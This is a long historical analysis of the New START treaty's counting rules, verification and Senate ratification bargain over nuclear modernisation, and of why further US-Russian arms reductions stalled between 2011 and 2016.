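The rule makes a large difference. Take a force that the United States could have kept at exactly the limit:

- 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each count as 400.
- 240 submarine-launched missiles carrying 1,090 warheads between them count as 1,090.
- 60 bombers (41 B-52s and 19 B-2s) count as 60.

New START counts each bomber as one warhead, so a force with 1,490 missile warheads and 60 bombers has a total of 1,550. But a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 can carry 16 bombs, so 41 B-52s and 19 B-2s could carry 1,124 weapons. Fully loaded, the force would have 2,614 warheads and still comply. In practice the Air Force had fewer bomber weapons, which the Congressional Research Service estimated at about 500 in 2010.

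### How deep the cuts were

The administration's headline figure was a 30 percent cut, which appears in the State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*. It compares New START's limit of 1,550 warheads with the 2,200 allowed by the 2002 Moscow Treaty (SORT), a reduction of 29.5 percent. But the Moscow Treaty's limit was a range, from 1,700 to 2,200. New Paradigms Forum's critique, *The “New START” Agreement*, pointed out that a country already at the bottom of that range would have to remove only 150 warheads, or less than 9 percent.

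Even that comparison is too generous, because the counting rule had changed. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted the weapons stored near its bombers. The Congressional Research Service's estimate for 2010 was 2,152 American warheads, with 1,652 on missiles and 500 for 94 bombers. New START counts each bomber as one warhead, so the same force counts as 1,652 + 94 = 1,746. The rule change alone therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction from 2,152 to 1,550.

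Official figures became available once the treaty was in force. The table uses data from the first exchange, as reproduced in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Some New START data released* (2011).

| | Limit | United States, 5 Feb 2011 | US cut needed | Russia, 5 Feb 2011 | Russian cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 250 (14%) | 1,537 | None |
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 700 | 882 | 182 (21%) | 521 | None |
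| Launchers in all | 800 | 1,124 | 324 (29%) | 865 | 65 (8%) |

Russia was under two of the three limits on the day the treaty took effect. Collina (2011) remarked in *It's Official* that this may have surprised people who had followed the Senate debate. The rule that counted each bomber as one warhead did much to keep Russia under the warhead limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, bombers accounted for only 76 of Russia's 1,537 warheads, which leaves 1,461 on missiles. The Congressional Research Service attributed 856 warheads to Russia's bombers in 2010, and counting those instead would have brought the total to about 2,300. The number of delivery vehicles was low because Russia was retiring old Soviet missiles faster than it could build new ones. The treaty capped how far Russia could rebuild, but it could still have added 179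 delivery vehicles.

The United States had to make reductions, but it destroyed little that it was still using. It filled in about 100 silos that had stood empty for years. It stopped counting B-1 bombers, which no longer carried nuclear weapons, and four submarines already converted to other missions. It also disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines and took warheads off missiles. The Air Force emptied 50 more silos but kept them in working order, after several members of Congress insisted on keeping all 450. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018.

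### How each side checked the other

Twice a year, the two governments exchanged figures on their strategic forces. In between, they notified each other of changes, such as when a missile moved between sites. The State Department listed 43 types of notification. Every missile and bomber had a serial number in a shared database, so a spare missile in the wrong place was itself a violation.

Each country could also make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at operational missile, submarine and bomber bases. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads were on each missile at the base. They then picked one missile, and their hosts had to let them count its warheads, which were covered to hide everything except their number. No earlier treaty had provided for a direct count, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), a history by two arms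 control advocates.

Checking even ten missiles a year could expose cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random picks from the whole force would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the country would run that risk again every year.

Critics complained that START I had stricter verification. It had allowed the United States to keep monitors permanently outside the Russian plant at Votkinsk, which assembled mobile missiles, and had given each side the data from almost all of the other's missile tests. New START ended the permanent monitoring and provided for data from at most five tests a year. Gates, still secretary of defence, replied that Russia could not gain a meaningful military advantage by cheating, because the United States could respond by adding warheads to its own missiles. This response depended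 on a large American reserve of stored warheads, which the treaty did not limit.

The administration's better argument was that rejecting the treaty would mean no inspections at all, since inspections had stopped when START I expired. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US strategic forces, told Congress that without a treaty the United States would have neither limits on Russian forces nor "insight into what they're doing".

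### What the treaty left out

Like the Moscow Treaty, New START did not limit stored warheads. The US stockpile was 5,066 warheads in 2010, and the 1,800 in the first count were little more than a third of that. The treaty did not limit tactical warheads either, and Russia had several times as many as the United States. Obama and Medvedev had agreed in April 2009 to negotiate only on strategic offensive arms. When he signed the treaty, Obama called for further talks that would include stored and tactical weapons. Those talks would have been the first to cover both countries' whole arsenals.

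Missile defence was also largely outside the treaty. In the preamble to the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the two governments recognise a link between offensive and defensive arms and agree that "current" defences do not undermine either side's deterrent. The only binding rule on missile defence bars both countries from putting interceptors in silos or submarine tubes built for offensive missiles, or the reverse. The Pentagon had no plans to do so, because new silos were cheaper. Russia said in a separate statement that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces.

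The treaty refers to abolition only in its preamble, where the United States and Russia say they are committed to Article VI of the NPT and to "freeing humanity from the nuclear threat". Article V explicitly allows both countries to modernise and replace their weapons.

### The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review

Two days before the signing, the administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of what American nuclear weapons are for. It was the third since the Cold War and the first issued as a public document instead of a classified one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*. The review was the administration's chance to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in US strategy, the Prague promise that depended least on other countries.

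The review made some substantive changes. It ranked nuclear terrorism and proliferation above a Russian or Chinese attack as threats. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that belonged to the NPT and kept their non-proliferation obligations. It also cut every US land-based missile to a single warhead, which made each missile a less tempting target.

The promise to non-nuclear countries did not cover those that Washington judged to be breaking the NPT, such as Iran, and nuclear weapons kept some role in deterring chemical and biological attacks. The Federation of American Scientists asked what would happen if Iran came back into compliance. American planners already treated Iran as a nuclear target partly because of its chemical and biological capabilities, and it was unclear whether the promise would end that targeting.

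Supporters of abolition had wanted the review to declare that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. According to The Washington Times (2010), Vice President Joe Biden was among those who favoured a shift of this kind, which would have allowed deeper cuts. The administration said it was "not prepared at the present time" to go that far and instead made sole purpose an objective with no date, like the conditions for abolition in Resolution 1887.

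The administration kept all three "legs" of the nuclear triad: land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. It argued that submarines were the hardest to destroy, that land-based missiles added stability, and that bombers could be moved visibly in a crisis to send a signal. If one leg developed a fault, the others could compensate. The administration also refused to lower the alert levels of missiles and submarines, and it kept the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles, according to a summary by the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. Keeping three ageing systems meant eventually having to replace them, whatever the Senate did about the treaty.

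### The four authors ask for money

The administration had useful support for spending more. "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 January 2010, called for urgent investment in the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and in the plants that maintain warheads, after five years of deep budget cuts. George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn wrote it, as they had the 2007 article calling for abolition.

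They thought this was compatible with abolition. The fewer weapons a country has, the more confident it must be that each one works. Verifying disarmament and detecting cheating in a world without nuclear weapons would also require the laboratories' experts. The four cited a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that existing methods could keep current warheads working for decades. The scientists worried about keeping skilled people, who lacked stable funding and felt their work was no longer important.

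The article supported laboratories, plants and scientists. It did not call for new missiles, submarines or bombers, which made up most of the plan the Senate received in May.

### The Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 attend. Democrats and their independent allies held 58 seats when the vote came, so at full attendance they needed at least nine Republicans. That gave a small group of Republicans a lot of leverage, and Jon Kyl of Arizona led the most important bloc. He wanted a long-term plan, with a budget, for extending the life of warheads and modernising the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

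Congress had already required the president, in section 1251 of the defence authorisation act for 2010, to submit a modernisation plan along with the treaty. Obama sent both to the Senate on 13 May. The plan, known as the 1251 report, came to $180 billion over ten years, with $80 billion for warheads and the plants and laboratories behind them and $100 billion for delivery systems. Linton Brooks, who had run the warhead programme under President Bush, said he would "have killed" for the Obama administration's budget, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

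The Foreign Relations Committee held twelve hearings and approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4 on 16 September. The full Senate put off its debate until after the November elections. On 17 November, with Kyl still holding out, the Obama administration raised its offer. The table compares the warhead budgets in the administration's May fact sheet, *The New START Treaty*, with those in its *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010).

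| Warheads, plants and laboratories ($ billion) | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | Total, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May plan | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 80 |
| November plan | 6.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.2–9.3 | 9.4–9.8 | 85–86 |

Holding out for months therefore gained Kyl's side $5 billion to $6 billion over ten years. About a quarter of the increase for the first five years was for the pensions of contractors' employees. A budget held at its 2010 level would have totaled $64 billion over ten years. The administration had offered $16 billion of the increase before any Senate vote on the treaty.

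The November update also gave a timetable for the delivery systems. The Navy would start building a new class of missile submarine in 2019 and send the first on patrol in 2029. The program would cost $29.4 billion by 2020. The Air Force would get a new bomber and a new nuclear cruise missile. For land-based missiles, the administration promised only studies and a recommendation to the president in 2014. It warned that the cost of two large new plants, one for uranium and one for plutonium, was still uncertain, with combined estimates from $7.9 billion to $12.3 billion.

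On 1 December, the directors of the three laboratories wrote to senators that they were "very pleased" with the new budget, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex*. The letter made it harder for senators to vote against the treaty on the grounds that the arsenal was being neglected.

Missile defence was the other main obstacle. When the debate opened on 16 December, some Republicans tried to strike the sentence about defences from the preamble, and others wanted to add language on tactical weapons. Any change to the text would have needed Russia's consent and might have reopened the negotiation, so the treaty's supporters voted these amendments down. They instead accepted additions to the Senate's own resolution of approval that committed the United States to modernising its nuclear weapons plants and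 deploying missile defences. Obama wrote to senators that the treaty put "no limitations" on missile defence programmes and that he would deploy all four phases of the system planned for Europe.

The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted against it, but thirteen other Republicans voted for it, including Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, who said it left the country with enough warheads "to blow any attacker to Kingdom Come".

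Russia's parliament had been waiting for the Senate to act. The lower house, the Duma, approved the treaty on 25 January 2011 by 350 votes to 96, and the upper house approved it unanimously the next day. The Russian legislators attached conditions much like the American ones. They called for money to modernise Russia's strategic forces and described the preamble's sentence on missile defence as an integral part of the treaty. Obama had just assured the Senate that missile defence gave no grounds for questioning the treaty's viability. The two countries therefore ratified the same text with opposite views of what it implied for missile defence.

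### Why the test ban never got a vote

The administration had planned to move straight on to the CTBT, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate had rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed. Steven Pifer, a former US diplomat, writes in Brookings' *How U.S.-Russia Relations Complicate Obama's Nuclear Arms Legacy* that officials expected the Senate to approve New START quickly and hoped to use the momentum for the test ban. But the fight over New START was so hard that no momentum was left.

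From January 2011, Democrats and their allies were down to 53 seats, so ratifying the CTBT would have required 14 Republican votes. Thirteen Republicans had voted for New START, and three of those had just left the Senate. The test ban was also harder to win support for. Unlike New START, which would lapse after ten years unless extended, the CTBT has no end date, and a senator voting for it had to believe that American warheads would stay reliable indefinitely without explosive tests.

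The laboratory money was meant to ease this doubt. In 2008 the four authors had proposed a bipartisan review of whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing and detect other countries' secret tests. The JASON findings on maintaining warheads were encouraging, and better-funded laboratories would have strengthened the case. But Obama had used the money to win votes for New START, and he probably had little left that sceptical senators wanted.

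Obama could still have asked the Senate to vote. The State Department ran a campaign to educate senators about the treaty, and outside groups were interested in organising public support, but Pifer writes that those groups saw no sign that the president was interested. In 2012 the White House wanted to avoid a fight over nuclear weapons during the election campaign. Obama left office without asking for a vote, despite his promise in Prague.

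### What the bargain bought

Defenders of the bargain can say that it worked. The treaty passed with only a few votes to spare, and the Arms Control Association's *Modernizing the Triad on a Tight Budget*, which is sceptical about the spending, accepts that the plan helped win Senate votes. In return for the spending, the United States got a cap on Russian strategic forces and regular inspections of them. It would have needed to spend much of the money anyway, because the existing submarines would begin to retire in 2027 and all three legs of the triad could reach the end of their service lives within 20 to 25 years.

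The bargain also gave supporters of arms control leverage over supporters of modernisation. In 2018 the Democratic senator Robert Menendez said that bipartisan support for modernisation was "tied to maintaining an arms-control process". Bob Corker, a Republican who had voted for New START, agreed that the two went "hand in hand".

Critics argue that Obama secured a small reduction by committing the country to a new generation of weapons. Makoto Takahashi, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called modernisation the "political price" of ratification and put its cost at about $1 trillion over 30 years. According to the Arms Control Association's article, the 1251 plan supported essentially the same force structure for at least another 60 years. Obama had promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons, but he was planning submarines that would be in service until about 2075.

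Joseph Cirincione, a prominent supporter of abolition, made a sharper version of this argument in Common Dreams in 2016. He wrote that a pledge to maintain the arsenal had turned into a programme to replace every weapon in it. Yet he mostly blamed Obama's officials and the president's loss of interest after 2011, rather than the Senate. At a congressional hearing that March, a Republican asked whether the administration had studied eliminating a leg of the triad. The secretaries of the Navy and the Air Force said they knew of no detailed study.

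The budget figures support Cirincione on this point. The 1251 plan cost $180 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated about $350 billion over ten years and $1.2 trillion over thirty. The warhead budget alone is now about $20 billion a year, double what the November plan foresaw for 2020. Kyl did not obtain these larger sums in 2010. The 1251 plan had left open the decision on a new land-based missile, and the programme grew while Obama was in office. The Trump administration continued it and added two new systems.

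Obama mainly gave up the ability to argue for a smaller force after 2010. He had told the Senate that he would keep and renew all three legs of the nuclear triad, and senators had voted on that understanding. Breaking that commitment would have lost him the trust of the Republicans he needed for any further treaty. The treaty was also much shorter-lived than the modernization he had promised in return. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026, three years before the first of the new submarines was due to go on patrol.

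## 2011 to 2016: why no second treaty followed

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Obama wanted another treaty that would also cover stored and tactical warheads, but formal negotiations never began. According to Brookings, the prospects for a new treaty faded in mid-2011, when Russian officials showed little interest in going below New START's limits and tied further cuts to a growing list of other issues. That October, Michael McFaul, Obama's top adviser on Russia, told a Senate hearing that talks on missile defence had stalled, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Defence* (2011).

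This timing rules out Russia's seizure of Crimea in February 2014 as the original cause. In the White House's *Remarks by the Vice President on Nuclear Security* (2017), Joe Biden said that Russia had refused to negotiate for the past three years, but Russia had already shown no interest for more than two years before that. Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency in May 2012 also came too late to explain the stall, and it may have changed less than it seemed to. Gary Samore, who helped negotiate New START for the White House, said that he used to call Medvedev "Putin's lawyer" and that it had always been clear Putin was in charge in Moscow.

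Russia's main conditions concerned missile defence, precise conventional weapons, the balance of conventional forces, and the arsenals of other countries.

### Missile defence in Europe

In November 2010 NATO agreed to defend Europe against missiles from Iran. The American plan called for more than 500 interceptors by the end of the decade, on more than 40 ships and at bases in Romania and Poland, as Collina reported in *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls*. The interceptors already at sea flew at about 3 kilometres per second. Later models would reach at least 4.5, and the Pentagon wanted the last of them, the SM-3 IIB, to hit intercontinental missiles while they were still climbing.

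Russia wanted limits on the speed, number and location of the missile-defence interceptors. Anatoly Antonov, the deputy defence minister, suggested capping their speed at 3.5 kilometres per second and their number at 100 to 300, so that they could not stop all of Russia's long-range missiles. Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's envoy to NATO, saw no need for a base in Poland, since any real threat would come from the south. He compared NATO to a hunter who invites a bear to hunt rabbits but brings a rifle powerful enough to kill the bear.

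The United States answered that it would have too few interceptors to justify the fear. New START allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads. According to Brookings' *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts*, the United States would have at most 44 interceptors able to engage a strategic warhead by 2017, while Russia had 68 around Moscow. A Pentagon official said that trying to defend against Russia's whole arsenal "would bankrupt us".

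That comparison assumes that Russia fires with its whole force intact, but Russian leaders were also thinking about retaliation after an American first strike. If such a strike destroyed 95 percent of the 1,480 warheads that Russia had deployed in March 2013, Russia would have 74 left, and 44 interceptors might stop a good share of them. If Russia had already cut its force to 1,000, it would have only 50 left. A strike that successful was very unlikely, because some Russian missiles were on submarines and mobile launchers. But missile defences matter more as arsenals shrink, which gave Russia a reason to agree limits on them before cutting further.

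Russia's concern was mostly about the future. American officials said that physics, not just good intentions, made the planned system harmless to Russia. The Russians asked what would happen if the United States decided to go further in ten years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-Russia Missile Defense Impasse*. No treaty prevented it from doing so, since the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

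### The failed agreement of May 2011

Russia first proposed a joint missile defence system with NATO in which both sides would control any decision to launch interceptors. NATO refused to give a non-member a say in its defence. In March 2011 Russia asked instead for a legally binding agreement that neither side would target the other's offensive missiles. Collina reported in *Russia Makes New Proposal on Missile Defense* that a senior US official thought a version of this, together with shared early-warning data, could lead to a deal by the summer.

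Ellen Tauscher, the US under secretary of state for arms control, negotiated with the Russians, and her office drafted a statement for Obama and Medvedev to sign at a summit in Deauville, France, on 26 May. According to Gertz's *Lavrov confirms US recalled its own missile defense proposal*, the draft had four parts. Two covered confidence-building and transparency and caused no trouble. The other two were an assurance that the United States would not point its interceptors at Russia, and limits on the numbers and capabilities of missile defences. Government lawyers feared that Moscow could treat the assurance as legally binding, an unnamed US official told The Washington Times (2011), and Obama did not sign.

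Accounts of who backed out differ. Tauscher called the newspaper's report "fiction". Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said on television in July that the Americans had withdrawn their own proposal. According to Brookings, both sides retreated from what their negotiators had tentatively agreed. Lavrov had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but the unnamed American official gave much the same account, and Obama had good reason to withdraw. Five months earlier he had promised the Senate that New START would put no limits on missile defence. In April, 39 Republican senators had written to him objecting even to sharing early-warning data with Russia.

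After Deauville, Medvedev told reporters that other politicians might solve the problem in 2020. The two countries' defence ministers met in Brussels on 8 and 9 June and made no progress. In November Medvedev said that the European missile defence system could weaken Russia's deterrent within six to eight years. He ordered new warheads designed to get through missile defences and threatened to put short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania (excerpts in *Russian President Dmitry Medvedev delivers statement on Russia*). Sokov (2011), in *Medvedev's Statement on Missile Defense Might Postpone Russia Dialogue Until 2013*, read this less as the start of an arms race than as a sign that Russia would not talk seriously until after the American election.

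In 2013 the United States took two steps on missile defence that tested Russia's motives, but neither changed Russia's position. In March the Pentagon cancelled the SM-3 IIB, the interceptor Russia had protested most loudly. In April the United States offered an agreement to share information about its missile defence plans, which would have given Russia years of warning of any expansion.

This is the best evidence that missile defence was partly a pretext, but it isn't conclusive. Russia had asked for a binding limit, and a later president could revive a cancelled missile. The bases in Romania and Poland were also still going ahead, and stopping them was Russia's main aim, according to *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative* (2013), an analysis by OSW, a research institute funded by the Polish government. Even if Obama had wanted to give Russia a binding limit, the Senate would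 have rejected it.

### Precise weapons and the conventional balance

Russia's second condition concerned accurate long-range weapons with conventional warheads. The United States was studying "conventional prompt global strike", a plan for weapons that could hit a target anywhere in the world within about an hour. Russia feared that such weapons could destroy its missile silos and command posts. An American president might be more willing to order such an attack than a nuclear one, and missile defences could then intercept the surviving Russian missiles. In December 2013, Putin said that these weapons and missile defences together could "bring to naught" all earlier agreements on strategic arms (Interfax's *Putin* (2013)).

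The United States replied that the programme would be small, and that New START already counted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles towards its limit of 1,550. But the treaty did not limit conventional cruise missiles, which the United States had in large numbers.

The third condition, on conventional forces, was an even more basic obstacle to abolition. By 2010 the Cold War positions had reversed, and Russia now relied on nuclear weapons to offset America's stronger conventional forces. Time's *Why Russia Is Rebuilding Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2016) put American defence spending at more than seven times Russia's. McFaul told the magazine that when the Prague speech came up during talks at the Russian defence ministry in early 2010, the Russians laughed. They said abolition naturally appealed to Washington, since its conventional forces would "dominate the world" if there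 were no nuclear weapons.

Some American supporters of abolition reasoned similarly. According to World Politics Review's *Why Obama's Nuclear Nonproliferation Commitments Fell Short*, one line of thinking in Washington after the attacks of 11 September 2001 held that nuclear weapons mainly helped weaker countries and terrorists offset American conventional strength. On that view, abolition would make the United States relatively stronger, which is why Russia would oppose it.

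The United States had no real answer to this, and Obama's method of reducing the role of nuclear weapons made the problem worse. In 2013 he told the Pentagon to strengthen its non-nuclear capabilities so that the country could rely less on nuclear ones. Each step gave Russia another reason to keep its nuclear weapons. Conventional arms control might have helped, but it was also breaking down. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and in November 2011 the United States stopped sharing data with Russia under it.

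The imbalance also blocked talks on tactical weapons, of which Russia had far more. The United States wanted the next treaty to limit them, but Russia refused to negotiate on them until the United States had removed its own nuclear bombs from Europe.

### Other countries' arsenals

On 22 June 2013 Lavrov said that further cuts would need "a multilateral format", because they would bring Russia and the United States down to levels comparable with other nuclear powers. According to OSW, Russia valued its position as the only country with an arsenal to match America's and did not want to sink towards the level of Britain, France and especially China. Russia also thought that a limit on American weapons should take account of Britain's, because British submarines carried American-made Trident missiles and had close ties to the US force.

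The argument that other nuclear states had to join the next round of cuts was weak at the numbers then under discussion. France had about 300 warheads, and China and Britain had about 250 each. Obama was proposing to limit the United States and Russia to 1,000 to 1,100 deployed warheads each, and the two countries had thousands more in storage or in tactical forces. Brookings argued that Washington and Moscow could make at least one more round of cuts together while asking the others not to increase their forces.

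Lavrov's demand did raise the question of when the smaller nuclear powers should join, which governments pursuing abolition would eventually have to answer. China had told the Security Council in 2009 that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. If Russia would not cut further without China, and China would not join until Russia and the United States had made much deeper cuts, neither country would reduce its arsenal.

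OSW concluded that Russia did not want to cut its strategic weapons further and was using Obama's enthusiasm to seek concessions elsewhere. Russia could have exploited its fears in this way even if they were sincere. It also had a practical reason to resist lower warhead limits. In March 2013 it had 492 deployed delivery vehicles to the United States' 792, so it kept pace in warheads by putting more on each missile. Under a lower limit, the United States could keep more missiles with room for extra warheads, then add warheads from its reserve if the treaty collapsed.

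### The Berlin offer

Before Obama could propose a number, he needed a new study of how many nuclear weapons the United States required. The Pentagon began one in the summer of 2011 and expected to finish in 90 days. It repeatedly pushed back the date, and in 2012 the White House put the study on hold until after the election. Obama announced the result in Berlin on 19 June 2013, almost two years after the work began.

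According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2013), Obama had determined that the United States could protect itself and its allies with up to one-third fewer deployed strategic warheads than New START allowed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the lower number was enough for deterrence and for their war plans. Obama said he would seek the cut through negotiations with Russia.

Despite the one-third cut, the new guidance left much of US nuclear policy in place. The United States would reduce the role of plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack, but keep the ability to do so. It would also keep all three legs of the triad, its bombs in Europe, a large reserve of stored warheads and "significant counterforce capabilities", meaning the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. In the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint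 on Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Hans Kristensen called the decision to keep counterforce capabilities perhaps the clearest sign that Cold War thinking had survived. That decision also kept alive the Russian fear of a first strike. Kristensen pointed out that the cut would not by itself require the United States to destroy any warheads, since it could move them into storage.

Russia never took up the offer. Putin, speaking in St Petersburg the same day, did not mention the proposal but said that Russia could not allow "the effectiveness of our nuclear forces to be decreased", according to TASS. Rogozin, by then a deputy prime minister, asked how Russia could take cuts seriously while the United States was building up its ability to intercept the remaining weapons (The Hindu). In August the White House cancelled a September summit with Putin, partly because of the lack of progress on nuclear cuts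 and missile defence.

### Why Obama did not cut alone

If 1,000 warheads were enough, the United States could have gone down to that number without Russia, and Obama had the legal power to do it. *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* (Woolf, 2013), a guide for Congress, describes two precedents. In 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical weapons from bases abroad without asking Congress, and was prepared to go ahead even if the Soviet Union did nothing. In 2001 George W. Bush decided on large strategic cuts before negotiating a treaty. In early 2013 officials were considering a similar approach, in which each country would voluntarily go below New START's limits while the treaty's inspections continued. The Moscow Times' *Russia Could Stand in Way of Obama's Nuclear Cuts* (2013) noted that Obama had instead chosen to depend on a government that was not inclined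 to agree.

The military argument for waiting was weak. In 2012 the Pentagon concluded that Russia would not gain a significant military advantage even if it broke out of New START, mainly because American submarines at sea would survive any attack. Yet the 2013 strategy aimed to prevent "large disparities" with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Little Content, Even Less Satisfaction in Obama's Nuclear Weapons Policy*. A visible gap between the two arsenals might worry allies and make it easier for Obama's opponents to criticize him, even if it made no difference in a war.

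Congress was a bigger problem. It could not easily forbid a president to take warheads off missiles, but it could refuse to pay for the work. In January 2013 Senator Jeff Sessions pressed Chuck Hagel, Obama's nominee for secretary of defence, to promise that any further cuts would come by treaty, but Hagel did not. Some members of Congress objected to cutting while China, India and Pakistan were under no limits and North Korea was adding weapons. In *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (2013) wrote that New START's limits were already too low. Obama still needed Republican votes for any treaty he wanted the Senate to ratify.

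Unilateral cuts would also have given away something Obama hoped to trade for limits on Russia's tactical weapons. That would have been a good reason to wait if Russia had been interested in the trade, but it was not, so Obama's condition let Moscow block reductions that the American military thought were safe. Waiting was also expensive, because an early decision to go lower might have let the United States delay or shrink its plans for new submarines and missiles.

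### Crimea and the Budapest assurances

Russian troops seized Crimea, a part of Ukraine, at the end of February 2014, and Russia annexed it in March. No arms talks were under way at the time, but Russia's actions made new ones much less likely and ended any serious prospect of Obama cutting deployed forces alone. Brookings cited a hopeful precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union held no arms control talks in 1984 but signed the INF Treaty three years later. This time relations did not recover, and in 2014 Washington also accused Russia of violating that treaty.

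Russia's annexation of Crimea also damaged a precedent for disarmament. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory. It agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Putin argued that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents.

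In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment like the one to NATO members. The memorandum obliged the signatories to go to the Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and otherwise only to consult. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia did not attend.

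It is debatable whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons, although many people concluded that it should have. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to build an arsenal it could use and maintain, while facing pressure from both Russia and the West. Either way, a government considering disarmament in 2014 could see that a written promise had failed to protect Ukraine. Libya was a similar warning, having given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 before NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011. The European Leadership Network's *Obama's Prague Vision on Hold* (2014) called it "hardly surprising" that some weak and isolated governments saw nuclear weapons as the only way to avoid Gaddafi's fate.

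### Pakistan and the ban on bomb material

Obama had also promised in Prague to seek a treaty ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Negotiations were to take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop the work. In May 2009, after more than ten years of deadlock, the Conference agreed to start talks. Pakistan accepted that decision but then blocked the procedural steps needed to begin, and from 2010 it openly opposed negotiations.

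Pakistan objected that the proposed treaty would ban new production but leave existing stocks alone. India had more material, so the treaty would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks too, which India and most of the other nuclear powers opposed. The problem had grown worse in 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rules at the United States' request. India could now import uranium for its power stations and, if it wished, save its own for bombs. Biden, who had steered the related US-Indian agreement through the Senate, was still citing it as an achievement in January 2017.

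The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and China was thought to have stopped too, so the ban would have required little change from them. It would have had the most effect in South Asia, where India and Pakistan were still expanding their stockpiles. Interested countries could have negotiated a treaty outside the Conference, but India would have had little reason to sign one without Pakistan.

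### How allies limited change

America's allies supported abolition in general but often resisted changes to the weapons that protected them. In 2010 Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Norway asked NATO to discuss the future of the American nuclear bombs in Europe. Several eastern members, which were closer to Russia, wanted the bombs to stay as proof of the American commitment. NATO's Deterrence and Defence Posture Review of May 2012 endorsed the existing mix of forces and tied any cut in tactical weapons to reciprocal steps by Russia. The allies also insisted that the whole alliance, which works by consensus, decide on any change.

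Kristensen complained that countries like Lithuania now effectively dictated American policy on tactical weapons. This led to another deadlock with Russia. NATO would not remove the bombs until Russia acted, and Russia would not discuss its tactical weapons until the bombs were gone.

Allies also helped stop the last big change Obama considered. In the summer of 2016 he looked at declaring that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. It had always kept the option of using them in response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack. Allies such as Japan and South Korea are near large hostile armies, and some of them believed this option helped deter a conventional war. Russia gave much the same reason for keeping its own weapons.

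Obama dropped the idea of a no-first-use policy because close allies and members of his cabinet objected, according to *Time Expires on Obama Nuclear Agenda* (Reif, 2017). Their case apparently did not convince him. In January 2017, Biden said it was hard to imagine a plausible situation in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first. He said he and Obama both believed that deterring nuclear attack should be the weapons' sole purpose, though they had not made that the policy in their eight years in office.

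The same review in 2016 covered several other ideas, including cuts in deployed weapons, lower alert levels for land-based missiles, and a delay in buying 1,000 new nuclear cruise missiles. Obama acted on few of them. In September he did get the UN Security Council to adopt a resolution urging countries to ratify the CTBT. The vote was 14 to none, with Egypt abstaining. The United States was one of the eight countries that still had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

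### What did advance

Obama made more progress on preventing nuclear terrorism. He hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments made their own pledges to remove highly enriched uranium, guard it better or join existing treaties. Ukraine, for example, gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist, told The World that the summits had led to "great improvements" in security.

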